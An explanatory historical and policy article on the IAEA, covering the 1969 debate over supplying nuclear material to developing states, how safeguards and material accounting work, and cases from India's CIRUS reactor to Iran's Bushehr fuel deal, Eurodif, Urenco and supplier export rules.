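The Soviet Union would provide toll enrichment either directly or through the IAEA. The agency could therefore have arranged one of the things it had been unable to offer. Unlike Brazil's proposal, the new restriction also gave states a modest reason to join the NPT.

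Britain was the most sympathetic of the four. It supported the aims of the resolutions and believed the Statute already allowed the agency to arrange much larger supplies, including long-term supplies for power reactors. If it was asked to supply material through the agency and could do so, it would propose the same commercial terms as for a direct sale. But it would not increase its pledge of 20 kg, because members had not yet used up the existing fund.

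The General Conference's Administrative and Legal Committee met on 26 September, the day after the Soviet and British letters arrived. After an exchange of views, the committee unanimously recommended sending the papers to the UN, according to the IAEA's report of the meeting. On 29 September, nine months after the General Assembly had referred the question to the IAEA, the General Conference asked Eklund to forward the Board's memorandum, the suppliers' letters and the record of its own proceedings to the UN. The Conference did not set up a new fund or ask the suppliers to change their terms.

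### Did low use show low need?

All four suppliers relied on the fact that members had used only about 1% of the pledged uranium-235. For research reactors, this was a strong argument, because at the rate of the previous ten years the remainder would have lasted more than 900 years. The missing contract terms also mattered little for a research reactor that needed a few kilograms occasionally.

The absence of requests to the agency is very weak evidence that developing countries did not want power reactor fuel. The United States conceded in its letter that the agreement with the agency lacked the terms most relevant to power stations, which could also explain why nobody asked. The suppliers therefore needed other evidence that demand was low.

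Such evidence existed, since developing countries had only five power reactor projects. The United States could also point out that any government that wanted better terms was free to ask for them. This is a reasonable answer, but the buyer's position was more difficult than it implies. Before committing to build a reactor, a government needs to know how it will fuel it for decades. A government that bought the reactor from the United States could negotiate the fuel at the same time, but one that wanted to use the IAEA had to plan its project around terms that were not yet in the agreement.

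The United States had a legitimate concern about enrichment capacity, since an open-ended promise to unknown customers could commit capacity that others needed. But that concern, like the point about countries' varying needs, is mainly a reason to settle quantities and schedules project by project. The United States could still have stated in its agreement that long-term contracts and toll enrichment were available.

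France's claim about "foreseeable needs" was the weakest part of the suppliers' case. The remaining uranium could have met the needs of the previous decade many times over, but it could not have fuelled even one large power reactor for its lifetime, and the agency was forecasting many more than one in developing countries by 1980.

The suppliers were therefore right that the agency did not need more uranium in 1969, but they should not have treated past use as a guide to what power reactors would require. More uranium on the old terms would probably have gone unused too. Resolution H's request for a study of commercial access came closer to addressing the real problem, and the American, Soviet and British replies all allowed for progress on it.

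### Who would pay for the projects

Pakistan's Special Nuclear Fund fared worse than the fund of material. The Board saw no prospect that the states whose support was essential would agree to it. Some governments opposed having a special source of money for one kind of development on principle. They thought each country should weigh nuclear projects against its other priorities. They also feared a new fund would draw money away from existing ones.

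The sums help explain their reluctance. The IAEA estimated that the reactors forecast for developing countries by 1980 would require $3 to 5 billion in capital, or about $270 to 450 million a year over the 11 years from 1969. The World Bank lent an average of about $300 million a year for electricity projects of all kinds, and in 1968 only $14 million of that lending was on concessional terms. A detailed feasibility study for a single nuclear power station cost at least $500,000, about half of what the IAEA could spend in a year on experts and equipment for all its members.

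The World Bank also declined to give nuclear projects special treatment. Its president told the United Nations that financing a nuclear plant would misallocate resources unless the plant was both a national priority and the cheapest source of power. The IAEA thought that these ordinary banking criteria missed some benefits, because even a first plant that lost money could help a country learn the technology, strengthen its bargaining position when buying coal or oil, and stimulate its engineering and scientific education.

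As development policy, the Bank's position is more convincing, because a country could often have gained more by building a cheaper power station and spending the savings on something else. But the states in Geneva were also asking for something in return for a security promise. On that view, it does not matter whether a reactor is the best use of development money, just as a seller need not justify how he will spend what he is paid. The difficulty with Pakistan's proposal was that it relied on both ideas. It called for special funding for nuclear energy, but only for economically viable projects, which the Bank said it was already willing to consider.

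That left the agency's own technical assistance, which consisted mainly of training, experts and equipment. The agency paid for it with voluntary contributions, for which the General Conference set a target each year. By the end of June 1969, members had pledged about $1.4 million, or 70% of the $2 million target. Only 60 of the 102 members had pledged anything. The target had not risen since 1962, and inflation had since reduced the value of the money by about $300,000 a year.

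Requests meanwhile grew much faster than the budget, as these figures for experts and equipment show.

| Year | Requested | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $690,000 | $619,400 | 90% |
| 1962 | $1,530,000 | $757,600 | 50% |
| 1965 | $2,500,000 | $874,000 | 35% |
| 1969 | $3,700,000 | $977,000 | 26% |

The agency approved 58% more assistance in 1969 than in 1959, but requests had grown more than fivefold. In 1969 it turned down 47 projects in 24 countries solely for lack of money. Even if the agency had met the target and spent all of the additional $600,000 on these projects, it could have approved only about 43% of what members requested.

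The 42 members that pledged nothing were mostly small contributors. If every member had pledged in proportion to its share of the regular budget, those 42 would have added about $166,000. Members that pledged much less than their share, including the United States, accounted for a larger gap of about $449,000. The United States had pledged about $454,000, which would rise to $650,000 if the other members' pledges reached a total of $1.35 million.

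Every year since 1963, the Board had considered raising the target and decided against it. Members that reliably paid their full share accounted for only 25 to 30% of the regular budget, so raising the target by $100,000 would have brought in only about $25,000. Members had also discussed paying for technical assistance from the compulsory regular budget, but this would have required amending the Statute, and too few members supported the idea. Instead, the Board appealed for more pledges and proposed gradually moving the running costs of the agency's laboratory to the regular budget from 1970, to free some voluntary money for assistance.

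It also encouraged states to apply to UNDP, which already provided about $1 million a year for projects that the agency administered. UNDP's larger Special Fund had never rejected a nuclear project within the agency's remit, but it had financed only five, while approving more than a hundred projects of all kinds each year. The obstacle was often domestic, because UNDP paid for what national planning agencies put forward. A country's atomic energy officials had to compete with colleagues who wanted money for health, schools and food, and they turned to the IAEA when they lost.

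The agency still relies mainly on voluntary contributions for this work, which it now calls technical cooperation. Members pay into a Technical Cooperation Fund, and each has a target share based on its ability to pay.

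## Safeguards as the condition for receiving material

The safeguards a government accepts in its project agreement are based on Article XII of the Statute, which sets out the agency's powers to check that its help is not used for any military purpose.

### The powers in Article XII

Before a plant runs, the agency examines the design of reactors and other specialised equipment to make sure that it will not further a military purpose, meets health and safety standards and allows inspectors to do their work. The operator must keep records that account for the material, and the agency can call for progress reports. Inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material, and to anyone whose job involves it. The state can send officials with the inspectors, provided this does not slow them down.

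The powers extend to plutonium that a reactor makes from supplied uranium. The agency must approve the method of reprocessing, and the recovered plutonium stays under safeguards. The agency can also require a state to deposit with it any plutonium the state does not need for research or reactors, and must return the plutonium promptly when the state has a peaceful use for it. This power was meant to prevent stockpiling, but the agency has never used it.

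If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a breach has occurred, it must call on the state to correct it and must inform all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend assistance and call for the return of material and equipment. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference may also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

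These penalties have limits. The agency cannot force a government to return material, and suspending help matters only to a government that still wants it. Willrich (1966), in *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*, thought the agency was unlikely to need the penalties in the foreseeable future, because a state would hardly accept safeguards on a plant unless it meant to keep its promise. That was reasonable when states chose which plants to submit, but less so once the NPT required them to submit everything.

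### Safeguards on an item and safeguards on a country

The older type of safeguards agreement follows INFCIRC/66, which the agency adopted in 1965 and extended in 1966 and 1968. Such an agreement covers only specified items. If a state imports a reactor under one, inspectors check the reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it produces, and follow the fuel into a reprocessing plant. The agreement doesn't cover a second reactor that the state builds nearby without foreign help.

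By mid-1965, according to Willrich, the agency had signed eight project agreements with seven members and taken over the inspections under American bilateral agreements with 13 members and British agreements with two. It had authorised 14 officials as inspectors. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had made a point of not requiring explicit safeguards on its own nuclear aid.

In the early 1970s, the agency published INFCIRC/153, a model for a second type of safeguards agreement, to carry out the wider duty in the NPT. Under these comprehensive agreements, a non-nuclear-weapon state declares all its peaceful nuclear material, and the agency verifies the declaration. According to the Zangger Committee (2000), a group of nuclear exporters, the NPT's parties called on suppliers in 1995 to require comprehensive safeguards for all new supply arrangements with non-nuclear-weapon states, including states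 outside the treaty.

In practice, inspectors mostly checked declared material at agreed points. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement, had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In response, the agency produced the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it also reports on its uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and fuel-cycle research, even where no nuclear material is involved. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work.

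The protocol is voluntary. If a state doesn't have one, the agency can at most conclude that the state's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. A protocol allows the agency, after a long evaluation, to extend that conclusion to all the state's nuclear material. As of June 2026, the agency had reached this broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements in force, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026).

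### How inspectors account for material

Inspectors compare what a plant should contain with what it does contain. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The opening and closing stocks are physical measurements. Additions include material the plant receives or produces, and removals include shipments and measured waste.

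The agency judges the result against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It also aims to detect the loss of that amount within a set time, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
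| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

These are working figures and do not mark a safe limit, since advanced weapons programmes need less.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 300 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 250 kg. Its books show 250 kg left, but its staff measure only 246 kg:

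MUF = 300 + 200 − 250 − 246 = 4 kg

Somebody may have taken the 4 kg, or it may be stuck in pipes and filters. It may also be measurement error, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some. Statisticians combine these errors into a standard deviation, σ. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal distribution, MUF will exceed 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so an inspector who accepts that rate of false alarms can use 1.645σ as the alarm level.

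| | If σ is 2 kg | If σ is 4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm level | 3.3 kg | 6.6 kg |
| Result with a MUF of 4 kg | Alarm | No alarm |
| Chance of an alarm if 8 kg has really gone | 99% | 64% |

With the more precise measurements, the inspector can conclude that measurement error is an unlikely explanation and ask the operator to find the material, although this does not prove theft. With the less precise ones, the inspector can conclude little, because a MUF of 4 kg is consistent with both no loss and the loss of a significant quantity.

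To have a 95% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss of plutonium, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the standard deviation of the measurement error (σ) must be no more than 8 / 3.29, or about 2.4 kg. This is feasible in a small plant, but errors grow with the amount of material. If σ is 1% of throughput, a typical planning figure for reprocessing, it is 80 kg for a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, which is ten times the significant quantity. Inspectors can calculate the material balance more often, and they add seals, cameras and continuous monitoring. Accounting is still much weaker at a large reprocessing plant than at a power reactor, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies.

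### Why small research quantities got lighter checks

Under INFCIRC/66, a state could ask the agency to exempt up to about a kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium from safeguards, counting the uranium by its uranium-235 content. As Willrich explained, the theory was that such quantities had little or no military value, and that accounting for every gram would burden both the state and the agency. Once a state exceeded the limit, it had to account for every gram of the excess.

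Above the limit, the number of inspections rose with the amount of material. The rules measured this in "effective kilograms", which for enriched uranium means its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A plant with no more than one effective kilogram had no routine inspections, one with up to five could have one a year, and one with more than 60 was open to inspectors at any time. The highly enriched uranium that Iran received in 1967 weighed about 5.6 kg:

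5.6 × 0.93² ≈ 4.8 effective kilograms

On the basis of that shipment alone, Iran could expect at most one routine inspection a year.

The exemption made it easier for universities and hospitals to accept material, and it let a tiny inspectorate concentrate on larger stocks. It also meant that the agency could lose track of up to an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium in each country. For isolated laboratories, the benefits outweighed this risk. Because the limit applied to each country's total, a government could not escape safeguards by dividing a large stock among many laboratories.

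A related concession, the small quantities protocol, proved too generous. States with little or no nuclear material can sign one to suspend most of their duties under a comprehensive agreement. The original version also suspended the initial report on a state's material, so the agency had trouble confirming that the state qualified. In 2005 the Board restored that report and some inspection rights for new protocols, and asked states with old ones to amend them. According to the IAEA, Timor-Leste brought the revised version into force in 2024.

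### What recipients wanted in 1968

The conference that requested the fund of special fissionable material also adopted a resolution on safeguards. According to the IAEA's 1969 reply to the United Nations, the resolution's main requests were as follows.

| Request | The agency's reply |
|---|---|
| Use instruments at key points, to keep inspection to the necessary minimum | It was developing them, but would still need trained inspectors |
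| Simplify checks on small research quantities | It already did not inspect facilities that held small quantities |
| Protect industrial secrets and let states challenge inspectors | Existing agreements already did both |
| Apply safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states | The United States and Britain had offered to open everything without direct national security significance |
| Avoid duplicate inspections | It was taking over bilateral inspections, but some national laws and regional treaties stood in the way |

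The concern about industrial secrets was partly commercial. A country with its own reactor industry did not want foreign inspectors to learn its methods, especially if competitors in the nuclear-weapon states faced no inspections. The agency's rules prohibited staff from disclosing what they learned, except to officials who needed it for their work. The American and British offers addressed the inequality but would do little to prevent proliferation, since both countries already had nuclear weapons.

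The right to refuse inspectors was a larger concession. The Statute required the agency only to consult a state before choosing an inspector, but under the agency's rules the state had to agree explicitly and could withdraw its approval at any time. This protects a government from an inspector it suspects of spying, but it also lets the government remove the people who know its plants best, as Iran did in 2023 when it withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors.

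The conference also wanted both suppliers and recipients to sit on a body that dealt with safeguards. In 1970 the Board set up a committee, open to all members, that negotiated INFCIRC/153. States that would be inspected therefore helped write the rules. This probably made the new agreements easier to accept, but it also helps explain why routine inspections stayed so narrow.

### India's test of a promise without inspection

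In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, later called CIRUS, as foreign aid. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run on natural uranium, in return for a similar promise. The IAEA did not yet exist, and it never gained the right to inspect the reactor.

India separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel in its own reprocessing plant. On 18 May 1974 it used some of it in an underground explosion in the Rajasthan desert. The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its word. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept this interpretation. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it in 1976, but could not recover the plutonium.

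The wording of the promise was one weakness. In the 1960s many governments took seriously the idea of digging harbours and canals with nuclear explosives, and Article V of the NPT promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of such explosions. India's reading was therefore not absurd, although the same device could be used as a weapon. The conditions that nuclear exporters published in September 1974 excluded "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons.

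The lack of inspection was the more serious weakness. INFCIRC/66 safeguards would have covered the reactor, the spent fuel and the plutonium, and would have warned suppliers before the explosion. India had accepted IAEA safeguards on its American-supplied power reactors at Tarapur and did not take the plutonium for its test from there. This suggests that inspection deterred diversion, but India may have had no need to risk a breach because it had an uninspected reactor.

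Safeguards on CIRUS could have prevented foreign aid from helping India build a bomb sooner, but they probably would not have kept it from ever building one. India had uranium, trained engineers and a reprocessing plant, and in 1985 it started up a larger research reactor of its own. Without the Canadian reactor, it would have had to build one sooner, at its own expense.

### Withholding help from Iran

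In 2005 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear work, and in 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council. That November the Board refused Iran's request for technical help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak, according to Boureston and Lacey's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Like CIRUS, the reactor had a planned power of 40 megawatts and a design well suited to making plutonium.

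In December 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran for continuing to enrich uranium and restricted the agency's technical assistance. The Board adopted the cuts by consensus the following March. DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007) reports that Iran was taking part in 55 projects. The agency suspended 10, allowed 12 to proceed only in part after case-by-case screening, and continued the other 33. The Security Council had exempted assistance for medicine, agriculture, safety and other humanitarian purposes. It had also exempted light-water reactors, so Russia could still finish and fuel the Bushehr power station.

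The cuts had little visible effect, since Iran went on enriching uranium. Their influence is hard to isolate because they were modest and accompanied by wider sanctions. But there is reason to expect little from them, because Iran had obtained its first centrifuge technology through a clandestine Pakistani network, not from the IAEA. The agency could therefore stop sending experts and equipment but could not take back the enrichment programme.

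The sanction works best when a state still depends on its supplier for the thing it might misuse, such as power reactor fuel, which the operator has to keep buying. It works less well for training, because the supplier cannot take back what an engineer has learned.

### Inspection and access in 2026

Most inspections continue without dispute. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and had checked over 1,400 facilities. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that the agency drew conclusions for 179 states.

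Iran is the main exception. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found it in breach of its agreement, this time for failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void in November. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026.

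At the time of the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi's report of that June. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this. Taking all of it as 60% material, the stock in significant quantities was

440.9 × 0.60 / 25 ≈ 10.6

The agency therefore has a good opening figure for its material balance but no closing one. It does not know where the uranium is, although it aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month. Satellite images have shown vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

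In February 2021, Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it has never ratified, although the Security Council has called on it to do so. At the same time, Iran stopped applying a rule that requires it to submit designs for a nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran prefers the older rule, under which it could normally wait until 180 days before the facility received nuclear material. The agency has reminded Iran many times that it cannot drop the newer rule on its own.

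The only step the Statute makes compulsory is reporting to the Security Council, and the Board did not report the June 2025 finding until September 2026. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, the Board had repeatedly deferred its report to give Iran more time, and this had not improved cooperation. But the first attacks came a day after the finding, so the delay provides little evidence of how Iran would have responded to patience alone.

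The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. The Security Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", and Iran's president offered to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The damaged plants are dangerous, but that does not explain why Iran has withheld reports on its material or kept inspectors out of facilities that the 2025 attacks did not damage.

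The exception is Bushehr, which inspectors visited in June and September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* says that the agency proposed gradual steps towards their return to other sites in a report on 13 November. At a Board meeting six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed facilities.

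## Sharing the benefit while the supplier keeps the sensitive technology

Safeguards can reveal that a state has misused an enrichment plant, but the state still has the plant. Suppliers have therefore tried to share the output of sensitive technology while keeping the technology itself. For example, a supplier might provide reactor fuel but no centrifuges, so that it could stop deliveries if the recipient broke its promises. Governments have tried or planned four versions of this arrangement.

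| Arrangement | What the recipient gets | What the supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | A canal, harbour or underground cavity | The explosive device and its design |
| Fuel supply with return of spent fuel | Reactor fuel | Enrichment and reprocessing, and eventually the plutonium in the spent fuel |
| Shared ownership of an enrichment plant | A share of the output | The design of the enrichment machines |
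| Export limits agreed among suppliers | Reactors, fuel and less sensitive equipment | Enrichment and reprocessing technology, unless the recipient meets strict conditions |

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Article V of the NPT promises non-nuclear-weapon states the "potential benefits" of peaceful nuclear explosions, without discrimination and at a price that excludes the cost of developing the explosives. Gilinsky (2024) points out in *More on nuclear treaties* that these states insisted on the promise because they feared missing out on an important technology. But the treaty also forbids weapon states from handing over any nuclear explosive device. A weapon state would therefore have to bring and detonate the device itself, and the recipient would get only the resulting canal or cavity.

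In the late 1960s, a service that carried out nuclear explosions for civil projects looked useful. The IAEA's list of possible uses included digging harbours, storing gas underground, breaking up ore and freeing oil or gas trapped in rock. Nuclear explosives were expected to do this work much more cheaply than conventional ones, though they also released radioactivity. In December 1968 the UN General Assembly requested a report on setting up an international explosion service within the IAEA. The United Nations' *Establishment, Within the Framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, published in September 1969, contains replies from 40 governments, most of which wanted the IAEA to provide the service.

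Britain divided a project into three stages. Experts would study the likely effects and dangers, a weapon state would supply and fire the device, and engineers would then use the hole. Only the firing had to remain with the weapon states. Britain expected the engineering to take the most money and effort, and several countries already had the expertise for it.

The IAEA's Board proposed a separate agreement for each project between the agency, the requesting state and the weapon state it had chosen. Observers would check that the weapon state kept custody of the nuclear device throughout and that the explosion was used only for its declared purpose. Without these checks, a weapon state could have used a foreign canal project to test a weapon. Because the technology was still experimental, the Board wanted the agency to begin by exchanging information, using its existing staff.

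Brazil wanted to oblige the weapon states to supply nuclear explosives for any project the IAEA approved, and to open the service to all the agency's non-nuclear members, including those outside the NPT. It also insisted that a state using the service remain free to make and set off its own peaceful nuclear explosives. That freedom would have defeated the purpose of the arrangement, because a state that can build a device to dig a canal can also build a bomb.

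The service never carried out an explosion. The agency set up a small unit in January 1975, and an advisory group worked on the legal arrangements until 1977. Apart from early help with a safety study in Panama, the agency received only one inquiry, according to the IAEA's *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995). It came from Egypt, where a mission visited the Qattara Depression, a large desert basin, in 1976, but Egypt did not then request any explosions. In 1985 the NPT's parties noted that nobody had yet demonstrated the benefits of such explosions.

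The weapon states' own programmes explain much of this. The United States carried out 27 experimental explosions under Project Plowshare, which it ended in 1977. Some freed natural gas, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody sold it. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 and had some practical successes, such as putting out burning gas wells, but it ended its programme in 1988.

Test bans were another obstacle. The 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere also applied to peaceful nuclear explosions, which made it legally doubtful to dig canals with them. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", but it has not entered into force.

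Article V therefore had a bigger problem than custody of the device, because it promised states a share in a technology that turned out to have little civil value and offered them nothing in its place.

### Russian fuel for Bushehr

In a fuel lease, the supplier owns the fuel throughout and takes it back after use, along with the plutonium that has formed in it. Under Russia's arrangement with Iran for the Bushehr power station, the spent fuel also goes back to Russia, but Iran buys the fuel. Iran therefore wanted Russia to pay for the spent fuel, which caused a long dispute over its return. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organisation, complained in 2003 that Russia would be paying for its own fuel.

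Russia had agreed in 1995 to finish the reactor, which a German company had abandoned after Iran's 1979 revolution. The United States feared that the project would give Iran expertise and equipment useful for weapons. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2003 that Iran could make more than 80 weapons if it ran the reactor for five or six years and then left the NPT. His estimate assumed a reprocessing plant, which Iran was not known to have.

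According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*, American officials said in 2002 that they would stop objecting publicly if Russia took precautions such as requiring Iran to return the spent fuel. Iran agreed to return it in February 2005, and Russia promised to supply fuel for ten years.

Russia delivered the first 82 tons of fuel in the winter of 2007–08, and the IAEA kept it under seal until Iran loaded it, according to NTI, an American non-profit. The reactor joined the grid in 2011. Russian specialists ran it until Iran took over in September 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*.

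The supply has been reliable, even in wartime. After the American and Israeli attacks began in February 2026, Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, evacuated most of its staff from the Bushehr plant and planned to leave up to 50 volunteers there. By 24 November, Iran had refuelled the reactor and reconnected it to the grid, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Bushehr NPP resumes electricity supply to Iran's power grid*.

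The return of spent fuel appears to have gone much less well. Rosatom's chief said 210 tonnes were at the plant in spring 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2026). Holdren's figures imply that the reactor produces about 20 tonnes a year, so it would take about ten years to produce that much. It had operated commercially for twelve and a half years, with some long stoppages, so most of its spent fuel, and possibly all of it, was probably still in Iran.

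Cooling does not explain this. In 2005 officials estimated that the fuel would need two to five years in ponds before it could travel, so Iran could have sent back the older fuel years ago. Spent fuel of this kind is about 1% plutonium, which gives a rough idea of the stock:

210,000 kg × 0.01 / 8 kg ≈ 260 significant quantities

Iran cannot use this plutonium without a reprocessing plant. The return clause was meant to remove the plutonium from the country altogether, but most of it has probably not left yet.

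The arrangement also did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences*, American officials had presented Bushehr as a model since 2005 because Iran did not need to enrich uranium for it. But Iran had said from the start that it would continue to develop its own fuel cycle. Returning the spent fuel was still useful, because enrichment and plutonium are separate routes to a bomb and it is worth closing one even if the other stays open. Digges (2005) therefore goes too far in thinking that Iran's plans made the return of spent fuel somewhat academic.

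### Eurodif and Urenco

Iran's distrust of foreign suppliers dates partly from Eurodif, a multinational enrichment company that France set up in the 1970s. France supplied the technology and ran the plant, while its partners invested money and received a share of the output. In 1974 Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1.18 billion and acquired a 10% stake. The plant could perform 10.8 million separative work units a year, so Iran's share would have been

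10.8 million × 0.10 = 1.08 million units a year

or about seven times what Bushehr needs.

Iran never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif. After the revolution, the new government cancelled its agreements and stopped paying. In 1991, France repaid Iran's loan with interest. Iran also asked for its share of the uranium, but France refused because of sanctions. Iran has cited this ever since as proof that it needs its own enrichment, according to the World Nuclear Association.

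The case is less clear than Iran suggests, because Iran abandoned the contract first. But France's refusal showed that a shareholder has little protection if the plant is in another country whose government decides not to deliver. Eurodif was better at protecting its technology. Iran's later enrichment programme used centrifuges, whereas Eurodif's plant used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers.

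Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco under a 1970 treaty. By contrast with Eurodif, they pooled their centrifuge research, so the partners shared know-how as well as output. Later customers did not get the same access. Urenco's plant in New Mexico and the French plant that replaced Eurodif's both use centrifuges on "black box" terms, under which the host country gets working machines but not the designs.

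The best-known leak of centrifuge technology came from Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for an Amsterdam subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent more than two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, helping translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about the companies that made the parts. Pakistan used both to produce highly enriched uranium for weapons in the 1980s, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's most common centrifuge, the IR-1, is a version of Pakistan's P1.

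Joint ownership was not the main cause of the theft. Khan worked for a contractor, not a partner government, and a spy could have stolen the same designs from a purely national programme. But collaboration did give more people and companies access, and the German documents needed translating because the project crossed a border. Eurodif kept its technology but failed to supply one of its shareholders. Urenco supplied its customers, but the loss of its designs did more lasting damage, because Pakistan's knowledge of how to build centrifuges could not be taken back, whereas France could have resumed Eurodif's deliveries at any time.

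### The 2025 proposal for a Gulf consortium

The idea of a shared plant returned in 2025, during talks between the United States and Iran. On 11 May, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, proposed a consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American involvement, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. The United States included a consortium in its own offer on 31 May. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) reports that Oman had raised the idea, and that the United States wanted the plant outside Iran, with both IAEA and American monitoring.

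The consortium's members could have included the United States, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Turkey. The plant would have supplied fuel to countries that wanted civil nuclear programmes. In the meantime, Iran would have temporarily reduced its enrichment to 3% and stopped using its underground plants, according to Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025). The United States would also have helped Iran get new power reactors. *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) describes the offer as a bridge to the American goal of no enrichment on Iranian soil.

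Iran and the United States could not agree on where to put the enrichment plant. An Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran might be worth considering but that one outside was "certainly doomed to fail". Omani and Saudi officials suggested an island in the Gulf, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabian and Omani officials propose nuclear facilities for Iran*, although Iran could still have pushed for one of its own islands. On 4 June, nine days before Israel attacked Iran, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American offer and said that halting enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question", according to Sinaiee (2025), *Island vibes?*.

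The plant's location mattered because it would decide who controlled the plant if the partners fell out. Iran could expel the others and keep the machines if they were on its territory, but a plant abroad could leave Iran in the same position as with Eurodif. Black-box centrifuges would have offered less protection than usual, since Iran already knew how to build its own. The consortium could still have limited how much Iran enriched and brought in foreign staff who might notice a diversion. But The Week's *Iran proposes regional nuclear consortium with Saudi Arabia, UAE* (2025) describes both Gulf states as deeply sceptical of Iran's motives.

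### Export limits agreed among suppliers

Withholding enrichment technology achieves little if another supplier sells it. Suppliers therefore began to coordinate their rules in 1971, when a group that grew to 15 states started meeting in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. They needed a common list because the NPT did not define the equipment that required safeguards.

The Zangger Committee drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty triggers IAEA safeguards. The buyer must also promise not to use the resulting material in explosives. It can re-export listed items to another such state only if that state accepts safeguards on them. The rules are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export laws.

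The list attaches conditions to the sale of an enrichment plant but does not prohibit it. It has also lagged behind the technology. The committee did not add more detail on gas centrifuges until February 1984, more than eight years after Khan left the Netherlands.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which supplier states formed after India's 1974 test, went further. Its guidelines, published in 1978, called for restraint in selling sensitive plants and technology to anyone. In 2011 the group replaced this general caution with specific criteria for enrichment and reprocessing. The main ones require a recipient to

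- be a member of the NPT and comply fully with it;
- have no serious safeguards breach under consideration by the IAEA's Board;
- have comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force, or for now an approved regional system of inspection such as the one Argentina and Brazil share;
- promise the supplier that it will not use the transfer for explosives, will keep it under permanent safeguards and will control any retransfer;
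- apply international standards of physical security, safety and export control.

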